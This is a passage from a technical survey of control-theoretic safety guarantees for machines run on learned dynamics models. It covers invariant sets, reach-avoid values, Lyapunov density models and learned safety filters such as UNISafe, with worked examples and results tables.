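For F = 1, L = 1 and τ = 0.5, this distance is about 0.65. If S is farther than that from the edge of D, the excursions stay inside the data. By a first-exit argument, L then only has to hold for the plant inside D. The engineer still has to assume that it does, because ε bounds the size of the model error and not its slope.

*Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a recurrent set need not be connected and that the system need not move inwards everywhere on the set's boundary. This gives more freedom in choosing S, but a continuous-time system still can't cross a gap between two patches of data without leaving D.

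Siegelmann and colleagues use recurrence to certify stability from trajectories alone, without constructing a Lyapunov function. The number of trajectories they need grows slowly with the required precision but exponentially with the number of state variables. If an engineer generates the trajectories with g, the certificate applies to g, and extending it to the plant requires ε again.

### Results on known systems

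The table gives computing times from four studies. For Lechner and colleagues, it shows the version in which only the layers after the first have random weights.

| Study | System | State variables | Set found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Two vehicles, one following the other | 8 | One slanted box | 0.38 s |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Same | 8 | Family of 93 slanted boxes | 40.28 s |
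| Lechner and colleagues | Unstable linear system | 2 | Neural invariant | 760 s |
| Lechner and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 2 | Neural invariant | 40 s |
| Lechner and colleagues | Collision avoidance | 3 | Neural invariant | 154 s |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 13 benchmarks | 2 to 9 | Neural barrier for each | 0.5 to 19.0 s on average |
| Chung and Kousik | Double integrator | 2 | Chosen non-convex set | 12.6 s |

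All four studies used known dynamics, and none used a region derived from data. Harapanahalli and colleagues searched a chosen neighbourhood of the resting state. Lechner and colleagues specified only initial and unsafe states, Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose a state space for each benchmark, and Chung and Kousik chose the set itself. Their times therefore exclude the time needed to bound a learned model and fit the set inside an irregular D.

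An invariant set can cover only a small region, as in the vehicle example. The leader's controller was a network trained to steer around four obstacles, the nearest more than 3 units from the resting position. The first invariant set kept the leader within about 0.06 units of that position. This is enough to prove that the vehicles can stay there indefinitely, but proving that they can get there past the obstacles would require a separate reachability run.

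Retraining on counterexamples was essential for Lechner and colleagues, whose search succeeded in only one of six cases without it. Starting the training with simulated trajectories also helped, and the collision-avoidance task failed without them.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues trained their method on each benchmark from ten random starting points, and every run succeeded. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second, while FOSSIL, a tool that uses a counterexample loop, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80 percent of runs. On a two-variable system with an exponential term, however, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.0. The perfect success rate depended on the choice of network. On a four-variable linear system, the simplest network always succeeded, while two deeper ones succeeded in 30 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the settings.

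Knuth and colleagues show that the ball of radius ε around the end of a plan is forward-invariant, a small example of an invariant set for a learned model and a region built from data.

### Noise without a limit

A set is invariant only if no possible disturbance can push the state out of it. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so most systems have no bounded invariant set when such noise acts at every step.

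Suppose the scalar model is exact but Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 is added at each step. Even from the middle of D = [−2, 2], the noise exceeds 2 in size with probability 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. From anywhere else in D, the probability of leaving at the next step is higher. If p is the smallest such probability, the chance of staying in D for T steps is at most

(1 − p)ᵀ,

which tends to zero as T grows. The plant therefore leaves D eventually with probability 1, although this may take extremely long.

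A claim over a finite horizon is still possible. Starting from 0, the state's standard deviation grows towards 0.5 but never exceeds it, so the edge of D is always at least four standard deviations away. The probability of being outside D at any given step is therefore at most 0.0000633. Summing this bound over 1,000 steps shows that the plant leaves D in that time with probability at most 6.3 percent. Lechner and colleagues warn that even a 99.9 percent guarantee is insufficient for a vehicle deployed in the millions.

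Lechner and colleagues' own system has a source of unbounded randomness that its designers can control. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights at random, and Gaussian weights leave a small chance of an unsafe action at every step. The researchers discard any draw outside a verified range, which lets them claim safety for all time again. For the first two-variable system in the table, this range extended two standard deviations on either side of the mean. An engineer can't discard a gust of wind, but can sometimes justify a physical limit on its strength and include that limit in ε.

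A guarantee can also hold for all time under some kinds of uncertainty. Knuth and colleagues estimate constants from random samples, so their error bound may be wrong, but it is either right or wrong for the whole of D. If it is right with probability 0.975, an invariant set based on it is valid for all time with at least that probability, because the sampling happened only once, whereas noise acts anew at every step. An invariant set may also exist when the noise fades out as the plant approaches its resting state, even if the noise has no fixed upper limit elsewhere.

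## Finding where a controller can keep the system inside the data

Whether a set is forward-invariant depends on the controller, and a poor controller may have no such set where a better one would. In the earlier open-loop model, g(x, u) = 1.2x + u, the state moves away from zero unless the action u counteracts this growth. With the controller u = −0.1x, the next state is 1.1x, so any state except zero drifts outwards, while a stronger correction can keep the state near zero. An engineer who is free to choose the actions can therefore look for the states from which some choice of actions keeps the plant inside the data forever.

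### The largest control-invariant set

Let D be a set of state-action pairs, and let U_D(x) again be the set of actions that the data cover at x. A set C of states is control-invariant if it does not intersect A and every x in C has an action u in U_D(x) such that every point within ε of g(x, u) is also in C. A controller that always picks such an action executes only supported pairs, so by the earlier induction, a plant that starts in C stays in C.

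The union of two control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, because from each state the controller can still take the action that kept the system inside that state's original set. The union of all control-invariant sets is therefore the largest one.

To find it, the verifier starts with everything that is allowed and repeatedly removes states that cannot stay:

- S₀ contains the states outside A that have at least one supported action.
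- Sₖ₊₁ contains the states x in Sₖ that have a supported action u for which every point within ε of g(x, u) is in Sₖ.

Sₖ contains exactly the states from which a controller can guarantee k more steps in S₀. The iteration never removes a state that belongs to a control-invariant set C. Every state in C has an action that keeps the system in C, so if C lies inside Sₖ, it also lies inside Sₖ₊₁. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses this argument for systems with finitely many states, where the sequence must eventually stop shrinking. The set that remains is the largest control-invariant set, which may be empty.

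### A worked example

Suppose the plant follows

x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 0.3 and |w| ≤ 0.1,

where x′ is the next state and w is the unknown model error, so ε = 0.1. The data cover all states in [−2, 2] together with all of these actions, and the nearest physical hazard is at |x| = 3.

From a state x near the edge, the best action pushes inwards with the full 0.3, and the worst error pushes outwards with 0.1. The next state then has magnitude 1.2|x| − 0.2. It lies in [−r, r] if

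|x| ≤ (r + 0.2)/1.2.

Starting from r = 2, the half-widths are 2, 1.833, 1.694 and 1.579, and after k rounds the half-width is 1 + (5/6)ᵏ. It falls towards 1 but never reaches it, so the largest control-invariant set is [−1, 1].

The data cover every state between 1 and 2, and none of these states is near the hazard, but model error can force the plant out of D from any of them. Beyond 1, in the worst case, the state's distance from 1 grows by 20 percent per step, whatever the controller does. Starting at 1.5, the state moves to 1.6, 1.72, 1.864 and then 2.037. The plant may do better. If the model were exact, full inward push would hold the state at 1.5 and bring it back from anything lower, but the premises do not rule out the worst case.

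Now suppose the recordings contain only actions with |u| ≤ 0.2, although the motor can deliver 0.3. The half-widths become 2, 1.75, 1.542 and so on, approaching 0.5. In general, the half-width approaches 5(U − ε), where U is the largest recorded action. The engineer can enlarge the set by recording stronger actions or by improving the model to reduce ε. With U = 0.3, halving ε to 0.05 raises the limiting half-width from 1 to 1.25.

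The formula fails when it gives a half-width below ε, because the error alone can then push the state out of the set. With U = 0.11, for example, it gives 0.05. The iteration then reaches the empty set in round 22, so no starting state is guaranteed to stay inside the data for 22 steps.

### Stopping before the iteration converges

In the example with U = 0.3, every Sₖ is larger than [−1, 1], so none of them is control-invariant. Stopping after 20 rounds gives an interval of half-width 1.026, which guarantees only 20 steps inside the data. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017), which studies the same recursion for systems without a control input, proves that an iterate is invariant only if the next round removes nothing. It also notes that the recursion may never end.

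The verifier can avoid the problem by starting from a small control-invariant set, such as [−0.5, 0.5] in the example. It adds all allowed states from which some supported action is guaranteed to lead into the set, then repeats the step with the enlarged set. Every set in this sequence is control-invariant, so the engineer can stop after any step.

| Round | Inwards from D, recorded actions up to 0.3 | Inwards from D, recorded actions up to 0.2 | Outwards from [−0.5, 0.5], recorded actions up to 0.3 |
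|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.833 | 1.75 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 1.694 | 1.542 | 0.653 |
| 3 | 1.579 | 1.368 | 0.711 |
| 10 | 1.162 | 0.742 | 0.919 |
| 20 | 1.026 | 0.539 | 0.987 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

For linear systems without disturbances, *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) describes a version that starts from the origin and approximates the largest invariant set as closely as desired. For systems with disturbances, it gives an invariant set that contains the largest one but may extend beyond the allowed region by a chosen distance δ. An engineer using this second method would first have to shrink D by δ.

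### Reaching a target

To solve a reach-avoid problem with free actions, the verifier computes a value V(x) for each state. Let h(x) be the augmented margin, which is negative outside D and inside A, and let t(x) be the target margin, which is negative outside the target. In this section a margin of zero counts as success, because D and the target include their edges. The value satisfies

V(x) = min{ h(x), max{ t(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) } }.

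The outer minimum makes V negative at a forbidden state. At an allowed state, the task succeeds if the state is in the target or if some action leads to success for every possible error. The maximum over u comes before the minimum over w because the controller must act without knowing the error. If D depends on the action, the maximum includes only the supported actions.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this equation with the signs reversed and without the disturbance. In its example, a particle must reach a box without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular domain, and a single margin covers both collisions and leaving the domain. The augmented margin has the same form, with D in place of the rectangle. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) includes the disturbance and models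 it as an opponent with its own policy.

The equation can have false solutions, so the calculation has to start from V₀ = min{h, t} and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. For example, suppose a machine is parked, so that x′ = x. Wherever h ≥ t, the function V = h satisfies the equation and so certifies that the machine reaches the target from every such state in D, even though it never moves. Starting from V₀ excludes this solution because the certified region then grows outwards from the target one step at a time.

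### Reaching and staying

In the worked example with recorded actions up to 0.3, suppose the target is [1.5, 1.7] and the state starts at 1.35. The action −0.02 gives 1.62 − 0.02 = 1.6, and the error moves this by at most 0.1, so the plant is certain to reach the target in one step without leaving D. The recursion gives the same result, since the target margin is 0 at both 1.5 and 1.7 and so V₁(1.35) = 0.

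But the whole target lies outside [−1, 1]. In the worst case, a plant that arrives at 1.5 leaves D four steps later, as calculated above, and one that arrives at 1.7 leaves after two steps. The reach-avoid certificate is still correct because it only covers the time up to arrival.

For a machine that has to keep running after it arrives, the engineer should shrink the target to the part that lies inside the largest control-invariant set. Here no part of the target does, so the verifier correctly reports failure. A machine that has to remain at its target, like the hovering drone, could do so if the target were [0.7, 0.9]. From every state in that interval, some action between −0.28 and −0.04 makes the model predict a next state of 0.8, and the plant's actual next state, allowing for model error, is between 0.7 and 0.9.

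Removing the target from the equation gives the recursion for staying:

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) }.

This calculation starts from V₀ = h and lowers the value in each round. The states where Vₖ ≥ 0 form the set Sₖ. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) also gives a version that assigns a value to each state-action pair. The action with the highest value at a state is then a natural fallback when another controller proposes an unsafe one.

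### Discounted values

On a grid, the verifier can apply these recursions exactly as written. For larger systems, researchers fit V with a neural network, and the undiscounted equation causes trouble. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that repeated application is not a contraction, meaning that it need not bring two different guesses closer together. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ below 1:

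V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ·min{ h(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) }.

This equation has a single solution, but the solution can have the wrong sign. On a path that moves steadily towards danger, V is a weighted average of the margins along the way, so large early margins can outweigh a later violation. In the worked example, γ = 0.5 gives a positive value for every state up to 1.8, and γ = 0.8 does so for every state up to 1.2, although model error can force the plant out of D from any state above 1. The sign is correct in this example only if γ is at least 0.833. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) builds the discount into the definition of the reach-avoid value, so that the contracting equation holds exactly.

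### Lyapunov density models

So far, D has had a fixed edge. Kang and colleagues, who put a threshold on the density P(x, u) of the training data, get a different D for each threshold. Their Lyapunov density model is a single function that contains a control-invariant set for each of them. It is a continuous function G of states and actions that meets two conditions:

1. For every pair (x, u) there is a next action u′ such that G(f(x, u), u′) ≤ G(x, u).
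2. For every pair, G(x, u) ≥ −log P(x, u).

The first condition resembles the one for a Lyapunov function, since the controller can always keep G from rising. The second relates G to the data, because −log P is large where recordings are rare.

By Theorem 5.3 of the paper, for every density c, the pairs (x, u) with G(x, u) ≤ −log c form a control-invariant set in which P is at least c. By the first condition, a controller that starts in this set can choose a next action that keeps G at most −log c, and it can repeat this forever. By the second condition, −log P is also at most −log c at every step, so P is at least c.

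The least restrictive such function assigns to each pair the lowest density that the system will meet from there on, if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. To compute it, Kang and colleagues start from G = −log P and repeat the update

G(x, u) ← max{ −log P(x, u), min over u′ of γG(f(x, u), u′) }.

With γ = 1, the values rise in each round and converge to the least restrictive function wherever it is finite. This is the recursion for staying inside a set, but with the sign reversed, log P − log c as the margin, and no disturbance.

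For a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards when left alone, this calculation took roughly a minute on about four million grid points. Two sets of recordings gave different results. The first contained small random actions spread evenly over the states. At a high density threshold, its control-invariant set was very small because the actions needed to stop the spiral were rare. The second came from a noisy controller that stabilized the system, and most of its dense region was control-invariant.

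### Why looking further ahead is not enough

A planner that only checks the density at each of its next H steps can fail to achieve the same result. Example 7.1 in the paper shows that for every H there is a set of recordings on which it fails, even if it knows f and P exactly.

The system moves along the integers, and each action is added to the current position. The planner starts at 0 and earns more for larger actions, so it prefers to go right. For H = 3, the recordings are distributed as follows:

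- At positions 0, 1 and 2, the action +1 has probability 1/8 each.
- At positions 0, −1 and −2, the action −1 has probability 1/8 each.
- At position −3, the action 0 has probability 1/8.
- At position 3, the remaining 1/8 is divided among K different actions.

If the threshold is 1/8, the planner finds three permitted steps to the right and takes the first. At position 1, no recorded action leads back. The only recorded route leads to position 3, where every action has density 1/(8K), and K can be arbitrarily large. The Lyapunov density model rejects the first step because the lowest density on that route is 1/(8K). It sends the system left to −3, where the system can stay forever at density 1/8.

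Looking four steps ahead would expose this trap, but a longer corridor would defeat that planner too.

### Errors in the learned function

Because Kang and colleagues do not know f or P, they fit a density model to the recordings, then train a network for G on recorded transitions, using the state the plant reached in place of f(x, u). G therefore does not depend on the learned model g, though the planner that uses G does.

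Suppose that every round of training fits the updated values with an average error of at most ε_fit over the recordings. Proposition 8.2 states that after K rounds, the average error of G is at most

R·ε_fit/(1 − γ) + γᴷ·M,

where M is the largest initial error. The recoverability R is the largest factor by which the density can rise along any trajectory. A large R means that the system can return from sparse regions to dense ones.

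The bound does not hold with this definition of R. A counterexample has two pairs, A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, where A always leads to B and B leads to itself. The density never rises, so R = 1. If each round overestimates G at B by 0.1 and fits A exactly, then ε_fit = 0.001. With γ = 0.9, the stated bound tends to 0.01, but the update passes an error of 0.09 from B to A, so the average error is about 0.09.

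The proof step that introduces R actually needs a limit on the total probability of the pairs that lead into a given pair, divided by that pair's own probability. Here the ratio is 100, and the corrected bound is 1. The ratio is large when well-recorded pairs lead to poorly recorded ones, which is the situation the method is supposed to detect.

Discounting weakens the guarantee even when training is perfect. It multiplies −log P at t steps ahead by γᵗ, so a threshold of c at the current step guarantees a density of only c to the power γ⁻ᵗ at that later step. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is about 0.002. The researchers used γ = 1 in two of their three experiments, for which their theory needs a further assumption about how the system settles.

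### The hopper, lunar-lander and glucose experiments

All three tasks are simulations.

| Task | State variables | Action variables | Recorded transitions | Source of the recordings | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 12 | 3 | 8.5 million | Expert controllers with added noise | Hop to a chosen position |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 1.65 million | Expert controller with added noise | Land on a chosen pad |
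| Blood glucose | 2 | 1 | 1 million | Standard feedback controller | Keep glucose near 140 |

In each task, a planner samples between 1,024 and 8,000 random actions, predicts their outcomes with a learned model and takes the best action that satisfies a constraint. If none does, a separately trained fallback controller acts. Kang and colleagues compared three constraints, based on the Lyapunov density model, the density alone and the disagreement among five learned models, with an unconstrained planner. With the best threshold for each method, the Lyapunov density model achieved the highest reward on all three tasks. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded, and the other two constraints had results in between.

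The threshold controls how cautious the planner is. On the hopper, a loose threshold let the planner exploit the model's mistakes, and the robot fell over. A strict threshold made it stand still, so it stayed inside the data but did not complete the task. With an intermediate threshold, it reached the goal.

The experiments use the rate of task failure, such as a fall or a dangerous glucose level, as a proxy for leaving the data, because most of the recordings come from states without failure. However, a hopper can leave the data without falling. For the hopper and the lander, the authors also assigned a low density by hand to the points where a run had ended early. This effectively adds physical failures to the unsupported states, as in the augmented unsafe set. A low failure rate may therefore come partly from these labels, which the paper describes only for training the Lyapunov density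 model.

The planners looked only one step ahead in every task. The results support the claim that checking density one step ahead is not enough, but they do not show how much a longer horizon would have helped.

### Control-invariant sets for a neural-network model

The 2025 study of recursive feasibility by Li and colleagues computes a control-invariant set for a model that is a ReLU network. Its guarantee comes from a calculation over sets, so it does not depend on how well a second network is trained.

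The method divides the safe set into small boxes and applies the inward iteration to them. In each round, it keeps a box only if a single action takes every state in the box into the boxes that remained after the previous round. If no such action exists, it splits the box and tests the pieces, discarding any that still fail at a minimum size. The iteration ends when a round removes nothing, and the remaining set is either empty or control-invariant. With N boxes of minimum size, this takes at most N + 1 rounds, because every round before the last removes at least one box.

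The grid therefore avoids the endless shrinking in the worked example. With cells of width 0.25, the half-widths over successive rounds are 2, 1.75, 1.5, 1.25 and 1, and the next round changes nothing. With cells of width 0.4, they are 2, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8. The coarser grid loses the states between 0.8 and 1, but its result is still control-invariant.

The difficult part is finding one action that works for a whole box. A quick interval calculation first rejects boxes from which no action can reach the remaining set. For the others, Li and colleagues write the propagation of the box through the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record whether each ReLU's inputs over the box are all negative, all positive or mixed. The action is an unknown in the same problem. The intervals overestimate the network's output,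 so the solver may miss a suitable action, but any action it returns is correct. The method stores this action with the box, which provides a backup controller without extra computation.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a lane-keeping task. The car is 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, and it travels at 6 metres per second in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The model has two hidden layers, with 8 and 4 neurons, and two state variables that describe the car's sideways position and heading. With a steering limit of 5 degrees and 1,024 boxes, the iteration stopped after 27 rounds, far below the limit of 1,025. It made 5,478 solver calls averaging 0.0765 seconds each, which took about seven minutes in total. With 4,096 boxes, it took 48 rounds and found a larger set. With a steering limit of 20 degrees, the whole safe box was control-invariant after one round.

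The researchers then added the set to a planner that looks five steps ahead. Only the first predicted state has to lie in the set, because from there a valid next step always exists. The planner took an average of 0.0074 seconds per decision and kept the car in its lane even when the commanded position alternated between the two lane boundaries. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the offline calculation would be much harder for a machine with a dozen variables.

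### A guarantee for the network

Li and colleagues prove their theorems about the network, treating its predictions as the system's actual motion without bounding their error. In the lane example, the network imitates a standard set of equations for a car. Li and colleagues say these equations serve only to give the network a physical interpretation, and they leave the mismatch between the network and the equations to future work.

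The method could be extended to the plant by widening each predicted box by ε before checking that it lies in the remaining set, which would keep the constraints linear. Measured squared errors were below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the state and action ranges, or about 0.011 metres per step. That is roughly a quarter of the smallest box's side in the coarser grid. The errors were measured at sampled points, so a proof would still need a bound that holds between them.

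The example also has no unsupported states, because the researchers drew a million training samples densely from the entire range of states and actions. With real recordings, the engineer would delete the boxes that D does not cover and allow only supported actions in the remaining boxes. Unions of boxes can represent holes and irregular edges, so the calculation would not have to change.

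## Learned safety filters that treat unfamiliar states as failures

Dividing the state space into boxes works for a car with two state variables, but a robot that steers by camera has far more, since even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. Researchers therefore train an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state, and a world model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. They also learn the support set and the value function from data.

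A learned safety filter checks every action that a controller proposes and replaces those that appear to lead towards failure. Treating unsupported states as failures still makes sense here, but the learned parts have no proved error bound. The induction therefore no longer applies, and engineers have to judge the filter mainly by experiment.

### Barrier functions from safe demonstrations

A barrier certificate separates safe from unsafe states under a fixed controller. A control barrier function B does the same for a system that can choose its actions. It is at least zero on a safe set and negative everywhere else, and in every safe state some action u satisfies

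Ḃ(x, u) + γ(B(x)) ≥ 0.

Here Ḃ(x, u) is the rate at which B changes under u, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The inequality allows B to fall while the system is well inside the set, but not on the edge, where B = 0. The system therefore stays inside. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter executes the one closest to the proposed action.

A network that learns B needs examples of unsafe states, but recordings of a careful expert contain none. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) learns from such recordings, uses an algorithm to find the boundary of the data, and gives formal arguments for verifying the learned function. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) points out that this approach needs a model of the dynamics in advance and cannot take images as input,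 and that the boundary search becomes impractical for large data sets.

Castañeda and colleagues generate their own negative examples. They train a network to estimate how likely the expert is to take each action in a given state. For each recorded state, they draw random actions and keep those with a low estimated likelihood. A learned model predicts where each of these actions would lead after one step, and the barrier function is trained to be negative there. Predicting only one step keeps the negative examples close to the data, which helps the training.

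These examples can be wrong because the model must predict the effects of actions for which it has little data. An unlikely action may also lead to a state that the expert often reached by another route. In either case, training may lower B at a state that the data cover.

The researchers tested the filter on two simulated tasks with camera images as input. In the first, a round robot heads straight for a goal in a room with a square obstacle in the middle. In the second, a car that only drives straight has to get round a corridor with four right-angle turns. The table gives the share of time in collision, which for the room includes time when the robot's centre is outside the walls. Intervention is the summed squared difference between proposed and executed actions.

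| Filter | Room, time in collision | Room, intervention | Corridor, time in collision | Corridor, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| Learned barrier function | 0.28% | 109.2 | 1.56% | 278.1 |
| Likelihood of the action, strictest threshold | 2.48% | 189.1 | 8.78% | 750.8 |
| Disagreement among models, best threshold | 42.88% | 52.7 | 78.60% | 42.8 |

The barrier function had the fewest collisions and changed the actions much less than the likelihood filter did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two filters, because each tests 200 random actions and, if none passes, executes the proposed action unchanged.

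Castañeda and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee invariance. Training enforces the barrier conditions only at a finite number of points, so the filter may fail to keep the system in the region the data covers. The experiments use collisions as a proxy for leaving that region, because the recordings contain no collisions.

### Measuring unfamiliarity on the transition

UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, does not require every recording to be safe. It uses a classifier to learn known failures from labelled recordings, and it also treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. The simulated car that "teleports" out of an unrecorded hazard shows why the filter has to judge the transition and not just the predicted state.

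To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train several additional networks on the world model's latent states, ten for the car and five for a robot arm. Each network predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution. The predictions may be uncertain because the motion is noisy or because the networks lack data, and only a lack of data should count as unfamiliarity. The researchers therefore use the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

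u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution),

where H is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero.

For two one-dimensional predictions with the same standard deviation s and means a distance Δ apart, the formula reduces to

u = log( 2 / (1 + exp(−Δ²/4s²)) ).

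With Δ = 1, u is 0.12 if s = 1 and 0.69 if s = 0.1. The same gap between the means therefore produces a much larger u when each network predicts a narrow range.

Training several copies of the world model takes a lot of compute, and in tests by Seo and colleagues it gave less reliable uncertainty estimates than the additional networks did. But those networks are separate from the world model, and the researchers acknowledge that disagreement between the networks may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty.

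### From disagreement to a filter

The researchers add the disagreement u to the state as the uncertainty score. A transition counts as a failure if u exceeds a threshold θ, so the augmented margin is the smaller of the classifier's margin for known failures and κ(θ − u), where κ is a positive constant. Reinforcement learning uses this margin and the discounted recursion from the previous section to fit the value function for staying safe. Training uses only simulated rollouts of the world model, which last at most 20 steps for the car and 30 for the arm.

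The recursion takes a maximum over actions but no minimum over model errors, so it evaluates the transitions that the world model samples, whereas a proof would have to consider every transition the plant could make. According to the paper, the filter therefore optimizes for the expected safety violation.

The value network for the robot arm does not receive u as an input, so it assigns the same value to a predicted latent state whether a well-recorded or an unrecorded action leads to it. The filter therefore executes a fallback action if either the disagreement on the proposed transition is above θ or the value of the predicted state is too low.

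The fallback action may also be unfamiliar, so the appendix describes a version that halts the robot and asks for human help when the disagreement on that action also exceeds θ. In one test, the researchers changed the colour of a block the robot was supposed to grasp. The disagreement stayed below θ, so the filter kept working, but larger changes to the scene made it halt the robot.

### Setting the threshold

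If θ is too low, the filter blocks ordinary actions, and if it is too high, unfamiliar ones pass. Seo and colleagues set θ by conformal prediction, using trajectories kept out of the training data. They find the 95th percentile of disagreement across the steps of each trajectory, sort these values, and set θ to one near the top. For the car, which has 500 trajectories, they use the 476th smallest value.

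With probability at least 0.95, at least 95 percent of the steps in a new trajectory from the same distribution have a disagreement no higher than θ. The real-robot experiment had only 30 calibration trajectories and used 90 percent for both figures.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not establish how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will detect, because the calibration recordings contain none.

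Under the 95 percent rule, up to five steps in a familiar trajectory of 100 may count as failures. The researchers found that requiring every step to stay below θ made the threshold too high, because the disagreement estimates are noisy and a single high value would determine the level for the whole trajectory.

### Results for the simulated car

The car moves at 1 metre per second and can turn left, turn right or go straight. Its true equations of motion are known, so the researchers could compute the correct safety verdicts on a grid and compare the learned verdicts with them.

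In the first experiment, the car fails if it strays more than 0.6 metres sideways from the centre line. The 1,000 training trajectories never stray that far, so the filter can detect the danger only by detecting unfamiliar states. Balanced accuracy is the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. The last column gives the share of runs in which the learned fallback controller kept the car safe.

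| Measure of unfamiliarity | Safe states classified correctly | Unsafe states classified correctly | Balanced accuracy | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe, calibrated threshold | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.967 |
| Disagreement without separating noise | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.938 |
| Density of latent state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.769 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.790 |
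| Density of latent state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.640 |
| UNISafe, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 | – |
| UNISafe, threshold raised by 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 | – |

The density of the latent state alone missed 44 percent of the unsafe states, as one would expect if the world model turns unfamiliar transitions into familiar states. Including the action raised the balanced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.92. Separating noise from lack of data made little difference here, probably because the car's motion contains hardly any noise.

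The threshold mattered more. Raising it by 0.3 reduced balanced accuracy to 0.71, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy only to 0.90. The calibrated threshold worked well even though the researchers chose it without any unfamiliar examples.

In the second experiment, the car had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. The data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided every state from which a collision was inevitable and 50 random trajectories that could include collisions. A filter that counted only known failures classified 30 percent of the unsafe states as safe. UNISafe reduced this to 5 percent.

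The effect on actual driving depended on where the car started. Over about 10,000 safe starting states, the fallback controller trained only on known failures kept the car safe in 98 percent of runs, and UNISafe's controller did so in 97 percent. In 181 harder cases, in which the car started out facing the obstacle, UNISafe's controller kept the car safe in 82 percent of runs, compared with 63 percent for the other controller.

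In the car experiments, Seo and colleagues also dropped the penalty for unfamiliar states when the car left the recorded area, because a car that avoids the obstacle may harmlessly drive out of it. They tracked the car's true position to detect this. A filter that receives only images would not have this information, so the results do not show how much the penalty would restrict the car if it also applied outside the area.

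### Blocks and a wooden tower

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings, including failures. The researchers then ran a trained controller with different filters from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
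|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| Trained only on successful recordings | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 13.5% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |
| UNISafe without separating noise | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.9% |

Adding unfamiliar transitions to the known failures reduced the failure rate from 0.30 to 0.20. Compared with the filter trained only on successes, UNISafe had 8 percentage points fewer failures but 7 points more unfinished runs. Most of the 8-point reduction therefore came from runs in which the arm stopped making progress instead of dropping a block, which is usually preferable but leaves the task unfinished.

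The UNISafe paper reports that its method achieves the lowest failure rates. As a group, the variants that treat unfamiliar transitions as failures do, but the recommended version failed slightly more often than the one that does not separate noise. The difference of 0.02 could be due to chance. The variant with fewer failures also left 28 percent of runs unfinished, so comparing failures alone would favour a filter that often prevents the robot from working.

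The researchers also tested two offline reinforcement learning methods that lower the estimated value of actions missing from the training data but don't measure uncertainty. These methods had failure rates of 0.33 and 0.41, so lowering value estimates was not a substitute for explicitly identifying a set of unfamiliar transitions.

The last experiment used a real robot arm to play Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a wooden tower without toppling it. The training data contained 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 trajectories that had toppled the tower, but with a filter active. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that covered only known failures. When a person operated the arm by remote control, the filter corrected erratic movements but still let the person tilt and pull blocks carefully.

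### Forbidding uncertainty along a planned route

UNISafe learns from a fixed set of recordings. In reinforcement learning, a robot can also collect new data while it trains, which gradually enlarges the region it may enter. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for this setting called UPSi. It uses measured state variables rather than images and forbids unfamiliar state-action pairs outright.

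At every step, UPSi searches for a sequence of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The predicted states must satisfy the physical constraints, and the last ones must lie in a set where the system can remain indefinitely. To allow for noise, UPSi surrounds the planned states with a tube that should contain every state the plant could reach, and requires the whole tube to lie in a "certain set".

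The certain set depends on a ratio. If a is the variance due to noise and e is the variance due to disagreement among the networks, the certainty in one dimension is

a/(a + e).

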